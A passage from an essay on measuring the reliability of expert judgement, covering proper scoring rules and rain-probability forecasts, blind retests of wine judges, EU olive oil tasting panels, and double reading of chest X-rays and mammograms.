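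The same sum can be done for Finley. If he had said "28 per cent" instead of "favourable" and "0.85 per cent" instead of "unfavourable", his Brier score would have been 0.0153, against 0.0179 for someone who always said 1.8 per cent. That is a skill of 14 per cent, and it is exactly Doolittle's 0.14, because for forecasts with only two grades the two formulas come to the same thing. (Finley could not have known these percentages in advance, so this is what his sorting of the weather was worth, not what he could have published in 1884.)

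### Why the score rewards honesty

A forecaster who knows the scoring method may try to exploit it. With the Brier score this does not work. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is *p* but announces *q*. The forecaster expects to add (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and *q*² with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

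The forecaster can't change *p*(1 − *p*) by announcing a different probability. The other part, (*q* − *p*)², is the penalty for announcing a probability *q* that differs from the forecaster's actual belief *p*. It is zero when the two are equal, so honest reporting is the best strategy. Statisticians call any score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

Many sensible-looking scores reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they do not believe. Suppose an office averages the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30 per cent and says so expects a gap of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Saying "0 per cent" reduces the expected gap to 0.30. Forecasters in that office would learn to announce certainties they did not feel, and would appear to be improving in the office's own records. Under the Brier score,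 which squares the gap, the same forecaster expects 0.21 for saying 30 per cent and 0.30 for saying zero.

The derivation assumes that forecasters care only about their average score. It also takes their beliefs as given, so an honest but ignorant forecaster will still score badly.

### The probability of rain

Some American forecasters had been issuing rain probabilities for decades before the government asked all forecasters to do so. A Weather Bureau office in New Mexico issued them for the Pecos Valley as early as 1920. The Travelers Weather Service, a private firm in Connecticut, began in 1955, and the Bureau's offices in Los Angeles and San Francisco followed over the next two years, according to *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975).

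In June 1965 George Cressman of the Weather Bureau sent its regional directors a memorandum with a plan for using probabilities widely. *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966) reprints it. Cressman admitted that nobody knew how much error the science of the day made unavoidable, or how much the public would accept. In the meantime, he thought that the Bureau should tell people how uncertain its forecasts were and that probability was the most practical language for doing so.

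Histories date the nationwide programme to 1965, but many forecasters in the western states spent that winter practising on forecasts the public never saw. From October to March, six forecasting centres and 26 local stations recorded probabilities of rain every day, most of them four times a day, for periods up to 72 hours ahead. They chose from a fixed list (0, 2, 5, 10, 20 per cent and so on), and rain meant at least a hundredth of an inch in the official gauge. Forecasters entered their own squared errors on the data sheet, and the regional office sent back results every month. When the office added more stations at the end of December, it warned them that forecasters usually overdid the high probabilities. Over the six months, the original local stations improved on the climatological average by 21 per cent for the first 36 hours, and the centres that sent them guidance improved on it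 by 14 per cent. From 36 to 72 hours, the figures were 6 and 3 per cent.

Both forecasters and the public showed some resistance to the programme. Forecasters were reluctant partly because they feared blame. In *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, a report from the Philadelphia weather office, Stallard complained that forecasters trying to avoid criticism too often said flatly that it would or would not rain, when they lacked the skill to be so definite. The alternative was a word like "chance", which some forecasters used for 50 per cent and others for less than 20.

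Critics also argued that the public did not understand the numbers. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, tested this on 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. Only 39 per cent knew that the forecast referred to rain at a given point, and many thought it meant rain somewhere in the area. But when the forecast used words such as "likely" instead of a number, even fewer, 28 per cent, got this right. Ninety per cent correctly answered one question about the probability itself. People misunderstood the event being forecast, and removing the number would not have helped them.

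Forecasters were confused about this too. In 1972 Murphy and his colleague Robert Winkler sent questionnaires to 1,015 forecasters at the National Weather Service, as the Weather Bureau was now called, and got 689 back. The official probability was an average over the points in the forecast area. Only 40.1 per cent of the respondents preferred this definition, while 35.6 per cent preferred the chance of rain anywhere in the area, which can be much higher. Some said they used their own definitions at work.

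The questionnaire also asked how forecasters arrived at their probabilities, including which sources they consulted and in what order. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, found that about half were influenced by how they thought the public would read the forecast. Some of these forecasters moved their probabilities towards 0% or 100%, and others towards the local average. Proper scoring rules penalize such shading, which suggests that many forecasters were trying to satisfy an imagined audience as well as to score well. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, thought that little if anything was known about how forecasters combined maps, computer guidance and experience into a single number.

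### How good the numbers were

The Philadelphia office had run its own trial from February 1963 to January 1965, before the national programme began. The duty forecaster assigned probabilities four times a day, and Stallard compared them with the gauge at the airport. These are the results for periods 12 to 24 hours after the weather map on which the forecaster relied. (The half-forecasts arise because Stallard split forecasts of 15 and 25 per cent between the neighbouring groups.)

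| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Followed by rain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 80% | 35 | 28 | 80% |
| 70% | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 60% | 61 | 37 | 61% |
| 50% | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| 40% | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 22 | 33% |
| 20% | 157 | 30.5 | 19% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 20.5 | 10% |
| Under 10% (average 2%) | 781 | 22 | 3% |

For stated chances from 10 to 80 per cent, the observed share of rainy periods is within three percentage points of the forecast in every group. Some of this closeness is luck. If the true chance is 50 per cent, the share of rainy periods in a sample of 23 will often be about ten points off, so the 52 per cent in that row is weak evidence on its own. It is much harder to explain by luck why the observed shares rise almost exactly in step with the stated chances across eleven rows.

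Skill fell from 41 per cent for the earlier period to 5 per cent for forecasts 36 to 48 hours ahead. At the longer range, it rained after 34 per cent of the "30 per cent" forecasts, 33 per cent of the "40 per cent" ones and 31 per cent of the "50 per cent" ones. The groups are small (only 16 forecasts of 50 per cent), but there is no sign that the forecasters could tell these occasions apart. Most of the loss was in resolution. Forecasters working two days ahead still knew roughly how often it rained in Philadelphia and mostly stayed near that figure, so their forecasts lost less in calibration than in usefulness.

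The airport rain record used to score the forecasts was rather crude, because a shower could soak half the city and miss the airport. For five months Stallard also checked the forecasts against ten stations between Baltimore and Newark. The same forecasts then showed 55 per cent skill for the 12-to-24-hour period, up from 40. Not all of the gain came from the extra gauges, because Stallard also changed the definition of rain to require either a twentieth of an inch or more than an hour's duration. Scoring by the airport gauge understated the forecasters' skill, as Finley's district borders had.

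After a decade of the national programme, *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded that weather forecasters could state reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. The rain forecasts in the sample had an average skill of about 31 per cent across all periods. Their later review, *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, describes the field as unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that have been evaluated in detail.

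### Where calibration broke down

Professional weather forecasters are not automatically well calibrated. For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim collected the rain forecasts that The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, published on its website each day between November 2004 and January 2006. They compared 169,163 forecasts for 42 American locations, from the same day to nine days ahead, with hourly records from nearby weather stations.

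Same-day forecasts of 40 per cent or more matched outcomes well, except those of 100 per cent, which a single dry day is enough to spoil, but low probabilities did not. When the website gave a 20 per cent chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5 per cent of the time. There were 4,930 such forecasts, and if 20 per cent had been right, the observed share should have been within about 1.5 percentage points of it under Bickel and Kim's test. The forecasts were not fully independent, because rain in one city often goes with rain in the next, but that can't account for a gap of this size. The Weather Channel's definition of the number can't explain it either. The number was the highest hourly chance of rain during the day, and the chance of rain at some time in the day is at least that high, so this definition should have made the forecasts too low.

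Bickel and Kim blame the software, based on correspondence with Bruce Rose of The Weather Channel. Its forecasters set the probability indirectly, by changing a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. Anything below 30 per cent counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated 5 and 25 per cent as nearly the same. If so, a forecaster who noticed that the "20 per cent" days were mostly dry had no direct way to correct the probability.

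Another explanation is commercial. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the journalist Nate Silver reports that The Weather Channel overstated small chances of rain deliberately, because people resent getting wet without a warning more than carrying an umbrella for nothing. We can work out how strong that resentment would have to be. Suppose the audience punishes forecasters as the Brier score does, but multiplies the penalty by *k* whenever it rains. The best number to announce is then no longer the true *p* but the *q* for which

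*q*/(1 − *q*) = *k* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If an audience minds getting soaked about 4.3 times as much as a false alarm (*k* ≈ 4.3), a forecaster should announce a 20 per cent chance of rain when the true chance is 5.5 per cent. That preference would be enough to produce the error that Bickel and Kim found.

However, a company that feared unannounced rain should have avoided giving a 0 per cent chance of rain, yet about a quarter of the same-day forecasts gave one. That fits the software explanation better. Both explanations could be true, since a broadcaster whose software overstated the chance of rain would have had little commercial reason to fix it quickly.

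People rarely edited the forecasts for seven to nine days ahead, so these show roughly what the computer guidance produced alone. The most common forecasts for days eight and nine were 0 and 60 per cent, and 50 per cent was rare. But on day nine it rained only 12 to 32 per cent of the time, whatever the forecast. Skill fell from 36 per cent for same-day forecasts to almost nothing by day seven and minus 12 per cent on day eight, when users would have done better to look up the local average. Human editing had evidently added a good deal of skill to the shorter-range forecasts, but also the bias at the low end.

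### What daily feedback does

The usual explanation for the National Weather Service's good calibration is practice with quick feedback. Its forecasters answered the same question with a number every working day and learned the outcome by the next. In the western trial, they also calculated their own errors and received their results every month. Nearly all the stations became proficient within six months. But Diemer's report can't show how much of their success was due to the feedback, because it has no comparison group without feedback and the forecasters also had tables of local averages and, in many cases, guidance from the centres.

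Bridge players, like weather forecasters, face the same kind of question again and again. In a 1987 study, the psychologist Gideon Keren asked players, after the bidding, how likely the side that had won it was to take as many tricks as it had promised. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. Both groups learn the result a few minutes later, so feedback alone cannot be enough to produce good calibration. The experts had seen many more results, and probably had more reason to think about the odds while bidding. It is also possible that people who judge odds poorly seldom become experts.

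An experiment at the St. Louis weather office gives a better idea of what forecasters learn from feedback, because the same people answered a familiar question and an unfamiliar one about the same weather. From November 1972 to March 1973, 14 forecasters gave the chance of rain at each of five gauges in the city's area, which was close to what they did every day. They also gave the chance that at least one of 20 gauges across the whole area would record rain, which was not part of their job. Winkler and Murphy found that the forecasts for single gauges were quite reliable, but those for the whole area were considerably too low on average, even though the definition of an area forecast was printed on the response sheet.

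The forecasters should have been able to catch some of these errors without any feedback. Rain at one gauge counts as rain in the area, so the chance for the area can never be lower than the chance for any gauge within it. Murphy and Winkler found that a forecaster had put it lower on 59 occasions, about 8 per cent of the total. On most of the others, the forecaster gave the area the same chance as the gauge where rain was most likely, which would be correct only if rain never fell elsewhere in the area without also falling at that gauge.

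## Wine judging: blind retests

Some St. Louis forecasters thought rain was more likely at one gauge than anywhere in the area that included it. The two probabilities could not both be right, so anyone could see the mistake without measuring the rain. Wine shows have to rely on similar consistency checks, because no instrument or later event can show how good a wine was.

A few facts about a wine can be checked. A laboratory can measure the compound that causes cork taint, and some tasters can smell it at less than a billionth of a gram per litre, according to *Advanced Wine Assessment Course*, the Australian Wine Research Institute's notes for a four-day course for aspiring show judges. But a wine without faults may still be dull, and whether it deserves a medal depends on what the judges expect of it. *Observations on Judging & Tasting Wines for 40+ Years* (Pucilowski, 2019) describes a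 panel at the California State Fair, where Pucilowski was chief judge for 26 years. The judges knew their 30 to 40 Cabernets came from the Napa Valley and expected so much of Napa that they gave no gold medals. Pucilowski thought this was clearly a problem and stopped telling judges the region, but he had no way to work out how many golds the wines should have won.

Asking the judges for their reasons would not help much. Australian shows nominally give 15 points for appearance, 35 for aroma and 50 for the palate, but according to the course notes, very few experienced tasters, if any, consciously divide their points this way. They decide on gold, silver, bronze or no medal, then pick a number within that band.

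A wine show can still test whether its judges are consistent, because a judge who gives the same wine two different medals must be wrong at least once.

### Three glasses from one bottle

Robert Hodgson, a retired statistics professor who made wine and had judged at the State Fair, wondered why the same wine did so well in some competitions and so badly in others. He suspected that judges could not score the same wine consistently. "This is not rocket science," he said in Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*. Pucilowski and the fair's advisory board let him test this suspicion.

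Judges at the fair taste wines in *flights*, sets of glasses that they score in silence before discussing them. For the test, organisers picked wines at random. Volunteers in a back room poured three glasses of each wine from the same bottle and placed them in random order within one flight. Only one of the three glasses, called the "mother", could win a medal, and the organisers called the other two "ghosts". Each judge received four of these triplicates a year. The judges knew the fair was testing them but didn't know how.

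Hodgson's *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008) covers 2005 to 2008, when the competition tested between 65 and 70 judges a year. The judges sat in panels of four and tasted a flight of 30 glasses in which some wines appeared three times. About 10 per cent of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10 per cent sometimes gave the same wine anything from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than those they liked, so a show can probably put more trust in a rejection than in a gold.

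Whole panels could be inconsistent. Pucilowski remembers a Chardonnay whose mother glass won a double gold, while the same judges gave its two ghosts, the blind repeat pours, average scores of silver minus and bronze plus. The wine kept its double gold because only the mother glass's score counted.

To compare judges, Hodgson needed one number for each of them. He used a pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely a judge's scores for the same wine typically scatter. For each triplicate, take the three scores, find how far each lies from their average, square these distances, add them up and divide by two. This gives the variance, *s*². Then average the four variances and take the square root:

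pooled standard deviation = √[(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + *s*₄²)/4].

Suppose a judge scores the first wine 88, 90 and 92, the second 86, 90 and 94, and the third 84, 90 and 96, and rejects the fourth each time with 80. The variances are 4, 16, 36 and 0, which average 14, so the pooled standard deviation is about 3.7 points.

On one panel in 2006, the judge Hodgson labelled J1 gave scores for the same wine with a pooled standard deviation of about 4.7 points, compared with about 2.6 for J4. If the scatter follows a bell curve, J1's scores for two glasses of the same wine would differ by 5.3 points on average, and J4's by 2.9. The fair converts awards into scores between 80 and 100, with plus and minus grades for the medals, so each step between grades is worth roughly two points. On a second tasting, J1 would typically move a wine by two or three grades, and J4 by one or two.

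Hodgson also applied analysis of variance to the panels' scores as a whole. This method separates differences in score associated with the wine from those associated with other factors, such as who was tasting. The awards depended on the wine alone in only about half of the panels.

### Licensing a judge on one test

Four triplicates are too few to justify keeping J4 and dropping J1. If two judges were equally consistent, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between J1 and J4 in about one of every nine comparisons. A panel of four contains six pairs of judges, so a gap this wide between some pair would not be surprising.

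Testing the same judges again is a better way to find out whether consistency is a trait of the judge. Hodgson had two years of results for 26 judges. The correlation between their consistency in the first year and in the second was −0.01, so the first year's results did not help predict who would be consistent in the second.

With only 26 judges, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.4. A test of four triplicates also measures a judge's scatter with a typical error of about a quarter, which is enough to blur real differences between judges. If the judges' true scatter also varied by about a quarter, we would expect a correlation of about 0.5, which is outside that range. So lasting differences between these judges were probably smaller than the test's error, but they may have existed.

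Over eight to ten years of testing, Pucilowski noticed that no judge stayed in the most consistent 15 per cent, while those in the bottom 15 per cent tended to stay there. The turnover at the top is about what luck would produce. Of the ten or so judges there in a given year, one or two would be there again the next year by chance, and probably none the year after. The persistence at the bottom suggests that a few judges were worse than the rest. That is hard to reconcile with a correlation of zero, but a sample of 26 would include only about four judges from the bottom 15 per cent and could easily miss the pattern.

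If he is right, a show can use retests to remove its worst judges but not to certify its best. A much longer test might do both, but nobody can taste 500 wines in a sitting, whereas an examiner can test a chick sexer on 500 birds in half an hour.

Lake Tahoe News' *South Lake Tahoe restaurateur judges State Fair wine competition* reports that the fair once required every prospective judge to pass a sensory examination at the University of California, Davis, and claims that no other competition demanded credentials of all its judges. The fair later dropped the requirement. Pucilowski says that the examination was meant to test consistency, and that he learned from years of testing that nobody is very consistent.

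### Gold medals and weighted coins

Hodgson then followed more than 4,000 wines through 13 competitions (*An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, 2009). Of the 2,440 wines that entered more than three of them, 47 per cent won at least one gold medal, but 84 per cent of these gold medallists won no medal in at least one other competition. Winning gold at one competition did not change a wine's chance of winning gold at another.

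The organiser of one contest called the findings "hogwash", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*. The 84 per cent figure, at least, is less damning than it looks. Suppose a gold medallist has also entered six other competitions, and each has a 26 per cent chance of giving it no award. The chance that all six give it an award is 0.74⁶, or 16 per cent, so 84 per cent of such wines would get no award from at least one competition. Fairly reliable competitions could produce that figure if wineries entered enough of them.

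The lack of any connection between a wine's golds at different competitions is harder to explain away. In an interview reproduced in Meyer's *Fun With Statistics*, Hodgson said he took wines that had entered a given number of competitions, say five, and counted their golds. The distribution was almost identical to that of heads in five tosses of a coin that lands on heads 9 per cent of the time. At those odds, 62 per cent of the wines would win no gold, 31 per cent would win one and 6 per cent would win two. A wine no better than the rest would have a 48 per cent chance of winning at least one gold if its winery entered it in seven competitions.

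Competitions differ in their rules for awarding medals. *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois, 2025) compared five of the largest international competitions and found that a wine with 90 points would win gold at three of them and silver at the other two. Decanter World Wine Awards in Britain gives medals to about 82 per cent of entries, and Mundus Vini in Germany to about 30 per cent. But different thresholds alone cannot explain Hodgson's result. If all competitions ranked wines in the same order and differed only in where they drew the line for gold, a wine that won gold at a strict competition would always win it at a lenient one, and golds at different competitions would be strongly correlated.

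Judges at different competitions might still have different tastes and apply them consistently. One show's judges might love oak and another's hate it. Medal records can't distinguish this from inconsistent judging, but the triplicates at the State Fair can, because they compare each judge's score for a wine with the same judge's other scores for it.

### Allowing for luck and for caution

Judges who guess will sometimes give the same wine similar awards by luck, so anyone designing an accreditation test needs to work out how often a guesser would pass. Hodgson and Cao (2013) developed such a test for replicate tastings in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*. They let the examiner decide how many neighbouring awards count as "similar", and calculated the probability of passing by chance for each choice.

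The pass rule affects how many judges could pass by guessing. Suppose a guesser gives each of three glasses of the same wine no award, bronze, silver or gold with equal probability. The chance that all three get the same award is 1 in 16. If the examiner also accepts a mix of two neighbouring awards, such as silver, gold and silver, the chance of an acceptable set rises to 22 in 64, or 34 per cent. Under this looser rule, a test that requires acceptable results on all four triplicates would pass 1.4 per cent of guessers, while one that allows a single failure would pass 12 per cent.

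When Hodgson and Cao applied their test to results from a major competition, few judges passed. Many who failed had extensive experience in the wine trade, so the pair doubted whether experts can judge consistently under competition conditions.

Another weakness of the test is that not every judge guesses evenly. If the test accepts neighbouring awards, a judge who gives every wine bronze or silver will pass without tasting the wine, because their verdicts on two glasses of the same wine will never be more than one award apart. Pucilowski called this habit a way to spot a poor judge, since someone who never awards gold and never rejects a wine can always shift a little to suit the panel.

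Statisticians deal with this by comparing a judge's consistency with what the judge's own habits would produce by chance. The usual measure is *kappa*:

kappa = (observed matches − matches expected by chance) / (1 − matches expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 when a judge repeats every medal and 0 when the medals match no more often than they would by chance. Suppose a judge tastes 20 wines twice, gives ten bronzes and ten silvers each time, and repeats the same medal for 14 of the wines, or 70 per cent. Someone handing out medals in those proportions at random would match on half the wines, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4. A more cautious judge gives 18 silvers and two bronzes each time, but the bronzes go to different wines in the second tasting. This judge matches on 16 wines, or 80 per cent, which is more than the first judge. But random medals in these proportions would match 82 per cent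 of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa is slightly below zero and the results show no ability to tell one wine from another.

Plain kappa treats a slip from silver to gold as harshly as one from nothing to gold. *Weighted kappa* makes larger slips cost more:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed slip / average slip expected by chance).

If a judge uses all four awards equally often, two random awards will differ by 1.25 steps on average. If the judge's first and second verdicts on a wine differ by an average of half a step, the score is 1 − 0.5/1.25 = 0.6. Some statisticians square the differences before averaging, which gives different values. Hodgson once suggested 0.7 as the threshold for an expert. The judge in this example could reach it by changing three awards in every eight by one step and repeating the rest. Fewer than 30 per cent of the judges in the two studies he examined would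 have qualified.

### In the judges' defence

Bodington (2017), in *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates*, examined four tastings with hidden repeats, including State Fair results that Hodgson had given him. Judges tended to score repeats more closely than luck would explain, which counts against the popular conclusion that wine judges are guessing. About a third of the judges in these tastings were within one rank of perfect consistency, and about two-thirds were within two ranks. This is compatible with Hodgson's results, since a shift of a rank or two is often enough to change a medal.

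Most judges also agree with one another to some extent. *Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) compared the scores of 54 judges on 2,811 wines in a commercial competition, without using hidden repeats. Most judges' scores rose and fell together, but those of about one in ten looked no different from random numbers. This check needs no new data, since every competition already has the scores. It can't distinguish a judge who guesses from one with unusual but steady tastes, because both disagree with their colleagues. A retest can, because only the judge with steady tastes will repeat the same verdicts.

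Part of the scatter may come from the tasting conditions rather than the judge. In *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, Bodington (2023) notes that a hidden repeat comes at a different place in the flight, after different wines, and may be warmer or have had longer contact with the air. Judges have told him they are tempted to overrate a dry, acidic wine after several sweet, alcoholic ones because it is refreshing. In experiments in the 1950s, tasters favoured wines served early. In a later experiment, order swayed people who knew a lot about wine more than it swayed people who knew little.

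Thirty glasses is also a lot to taste at once. The State Fair eventually limited flights with hidden repeats to about 12 glasses, and never tested judges on their first flight of the day. Shorter flights may have helped, but Pucilowski reports that no judge in all the years of testing repeated the same grade throughout all four triplicates.

These excuses do more to defend the judge than to make the result fair to the winery. If a wine's medal depends on what the judge drank just before it, the medal is a poor guide to the wine, even if any taster would have reacted the same way.

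### Retesting would-be judges in Australia

The largest set of retests comes from the Australian course. Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, analysed the scores of 571 participants over 15 years, three-quarters of them winemakers. The organisers hid duplicate wines in large flights, and the tasters scored each wine for overall quality out of 20. Two-thirds of the tasters showed statistically significant consistency in how they ranked the red wines, but only half did for the whites. Most gave the same wine similar scores both times, generally while still giving different wines widely different scores. The results neither improved nor worsened over the 15 years.

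The Australian results are more favorable to judges than the Californian ones, but the two aren't directly comparable because the studies used different scales, wines and definitions of success. A judge can do significantly better than chance by the Australian definition and still give the same wine different medals.

Gawel and Godden also found that combining three tasters' scores made the results for red wines more consistent, though the benefit for whites was less clear. If three judges err independently, the scatter of their average is a single judge's scatter divided by √3. The average of three judges as erratic as J1 would have a scatter of 4.7/√3, or 2.7 points, making it about as consistent as J4 alone. A show that cannot identify its most consistent judges can therefore get much the same benefit by using larger panels. However, this calculation assumes that the judges don't influence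 each other, and State Fair judges discuss the wines after writing down their own scores and may then change them. Pucilowski thought that never changing a score was worse than changing scores too often.

Today the course repeats some wines within a flight, in other flights and on other days. The institute asks participants not to look for the repeats because, in its experience, trying to spot them doesn't work. It leaves out bottles that the group agrees are corked and reports four results to each participant.

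| Measure | What it compares | What the institute hopes to see |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The pattern of first scores with the pattern of second scores | Close to +1 (0 is random) |
| Average difference | The first and second scores for each repeated wine | Under 4 points out of 100 |
| Discrimination | The judge's average scores for different wines | Above 3 |
| Stability | How often scores rise on the second tasting and how often they fall | Close to 0 |

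The four measures detect different failings. A judge who gave every wine 87 would have an average difference of zero and perfect stability, but no discrimination. One who became two points more generous after lunch would keep good reliability but lose stability. The target of under 4 points is fairly lenient, because a judge who gives a wine 87 and then 90 is within it but has moved the wine from bronze (85 to 89) to silver (90 to 94).

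The institute calls the results a "snapshot" of four days and does not present them as a licence. It warns that a judge's performance is likely to vary from one occasion to another, as one would also expect from Hodgson's correlation.

### When the panel's verdict is the law

European Union law gives tasters more power than any wine show does. Since 1991 it has required olive oil to pass a tasting panel as well as chemical tests to be sold as extra virgin. Eight to twelve trained tasters rate the oil for fruitiness and for defects such as rancidity. The panel's head takes the median, or middle, score so that one unusual rating cannot disqualify an oil. Extra virgin oil must have some fruitiness and a median of zero for defects. Oil with a defect median up to 3.5 out of 10 is classed as virgin, and oil above that must be refined before anyone can sell it for eating.

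The rules include checks on consistency. If the tasters' scores are too widely scattered, the panel's head has to repeat the tasting. If an official panel rejects the grade on the label, the trader can ask for two other approved panels to taste the oil, and the label stands if both support it. The law defines the grade partly by what panels taste, so there is no truer measure of flavour to consult, and a panel can be wrong about flavour only by disagreeing with other panels.

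### Repeating the same mistake

A wine judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Gawel and Godden suspected that their tasters did better with reds because they could see the colour. Deep colour often goes with strong flavour, so tasters may have used it as a cue to quality, and colour is much easier than smell to recognise on a second tasting. The course notes warn that intensely coloured wines often score highly, and that a taster impressed by the colour may overlook some bitterness.

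A judge who scored red wines only by how dark they are would repeat the same errors each time, like the beginner who called every chick with a bump male. All four of the institute's results for that judge could still be excellent. An organiser who suspected this would have to change how the wines are presented, for example by serving them in black glasses.

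## Radiology: second readings

A judge who scores red wines by their colour will repeat the same mistakes on every retest, but a second judge without that habit may disagree and so reveal them. Second readings of X-rays began to be recommended by radiologists in the late 1940s, after a comparison of X-ray equipment unexpectedly showed how often radiologists disagreed with one another.

The US Veterans Administration wanted to know which of four kinds of chest X-ray was best for finding tuberculosis in mass surveys. Researchers took all four kinds of everyone at one of its institutions, from a 35-millimetre miniature to the large celluloid film that hospitals treated as the standard. Five experts read every set independently, then reread the celluloid films two or three months later. Yerushalmy (1947) reported in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* that one expert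 picked out 50 of the 1,256 celluloid films as suggesting tuberculosis and another picked out 100. An expert he called N found tuberculosis on 59 of the celluloid films but missed it on 24 to 30 per cent of the same people's cheaper images. N had also missed, on his first reading of the celluloid films, 22 per cent of those he called positive on the second, so much of the apparent fault in the cheaper techniques was N's own inconsistency.

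Nobody knew which people really had signs of the disease, so Yerushalmy went by the majority of readings. Five experts each read films made with four techniques, which gave 20 readings of each person, and he counted the 62 people with at least 11 positive readings as cases. By this standard, the celluloid film did no better than the others.

All 20 readings were positive for 21 of the 62 people. Across all 62, about 83 per cent of readings were positive. If every reading had had that chance of being positive, we would expect only one or two people to have 20 positive readings. Yerushalmy had to assume that 21 people had lesions too obvious for anyone to miss, and that each reading of the other 41 had a 28 per cent chance of missing the disease. The experts' mistakes were therefore concentrated on the same difficult cases, which limits how much a second opinion can help.

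The radiologist Henry Garland published a follow-up in 1949. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023), a history of the episode, reports that readers disagreed with each other about 30 per cent of the time and with their own earlier readings about 20 per cent of the time. These must be shares of the films that showed disease, since none of the five experts called more than 8 per cent of all the celluloid films positive. Many radiologists refused to believe the figures. Garland thought that people had to take such a test themselves to appreciate how fallible they were. Polanyi, who had read chest X-rays as a medical officer in the First World War, used them as an example of tacit knowledge. But trained readers could apparently each be confident of what they saw and still see different things.

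### Why Europe reads twice

In the same journal issue as Yerushalmy's paper, Francis Weber of the government's Tuberculosis Control Division passed on a suggestion that at least two people should read every survey film independently. Yerushalmy tested the idea in 1950, found that it reduced errors, and argued that a missed case cost more than an extra reading. But in 1955 two British radiologists complained in The Lancet that their country was still neglecting double reading.

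Lysen suggests several reasons. A second reading might almost double the work. Radiologists did not want to share diagnosis with cheaper staff, although a Dutch researcher had found that two inexperienced readers together could match two experienced ones. The experiments also assumed that the two readings were independent, but in practice doctors remembered doubtful films for months and discussed them with colleagues.

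Second readings were better suited to breast screening. From the late 1980s, European governments set up programmes that invite every woman in a certain age range for a mammogram, and readers go through the images in batches a day or two later. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of double reading of mammograms in breast cancer screening* (Dinnes, Moss and colleagues, 2001), a review, found that about half of the countries with mammography screening had adopted double reading. Britain eased the shortage of doctors by training radiographers, the staff who take the images, to read them too. *Performance of Radiologists and Radiographers in Double Reading Mammograms* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) found no difference in performance between the two professions.

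The United States has no national programme of this kind. According to Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, women there mostly go to private practices or hospitals, on their own initiative or a doctor's advice, and one radiologist usually reads the images. No central body organises and pays for a second reading, so each practice would have to pay for it itself, which probably explains much of the difference. American radiologists call back about 10 per cent of women for more tests, compared with 2.3 per cent in the Netherlands, and Gommers attributes the higher rate partly to fear of lawsuits over missed cancers.

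The Dutch procedure is typical of Europe. Two radiologists independently grade each breast on a standard scale, and each grade indicates whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree about recalling her, one of them looks again and either recalls her or passes the case to a third radiologist. In England, some centres leave disagreements to a third reader and others to a group. Norway refers more cases for discussion. According to *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009), which analysed 1,033,870 Norwegian screenings, two readers there score each mammogram from 1 to 5 for the probability of cancer, and every woman who gets a 2 or more from either reader is discussed at a meeting.

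### How many cancers both readers miss

Suppose that each reader misses a share *m* of cancers. If the two make their mistakes independently, both will miss a given cancer with probability *m*². If they always miss the same cancers, the probability is *m*. The difference between these extremes is *m* − *m*², or *m*(1 − *m*). The correlation *r* between their misses is the fraction of that distance by which the real figure exceeds *m*², so

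share that both miss = *m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.25, both readers miss about 6 per cent of cancers when *r* is 0, about 16 per cent when it is 0.5, and 25 per cent when it is 1. By the same formula, the second reader catches a share (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*) of the cancers the first reader missed. If *r* is 0.5, a second reader who catches 75 per cent of all cancers will catch only 37.5 per cent of those the first reader missed.

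The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies and put sensitivity at 75 per cent for one reader and 83 per cent for two, with disagreements settled by consensus or arbitration. By the guidelines' estimate, among 1,000 women, of whom about seven have cancer, one reader will find five cancers and two will find six. Rounding exaggerates the gain, because the unrounded figures are 5.25 and 5.81. A second reader therefore finds about one more cancer for every 1,800 women.

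If each reader alone misses 25 per cent of cancers and the two together miss 17 per cent, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.57. The correlation between the readers' own misses may be lower, because the 17 per cent includes cancers that one of them caught but a third reader dismissed.

English data allow a more direct estimate. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) covers 401,682 women whose second reader could not see the first reader's decision. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 6,856 of them at that screen, before the next one or at the next one. The first reader had cleared 49 per cent of these 6,856 women, the second had cleared 46 per cent, and both had cleared 43 per cent. If the decisions had been independent, both would have cleared 23 per cent. The correlation between the two readers' decisions on these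 women is about 0.8.

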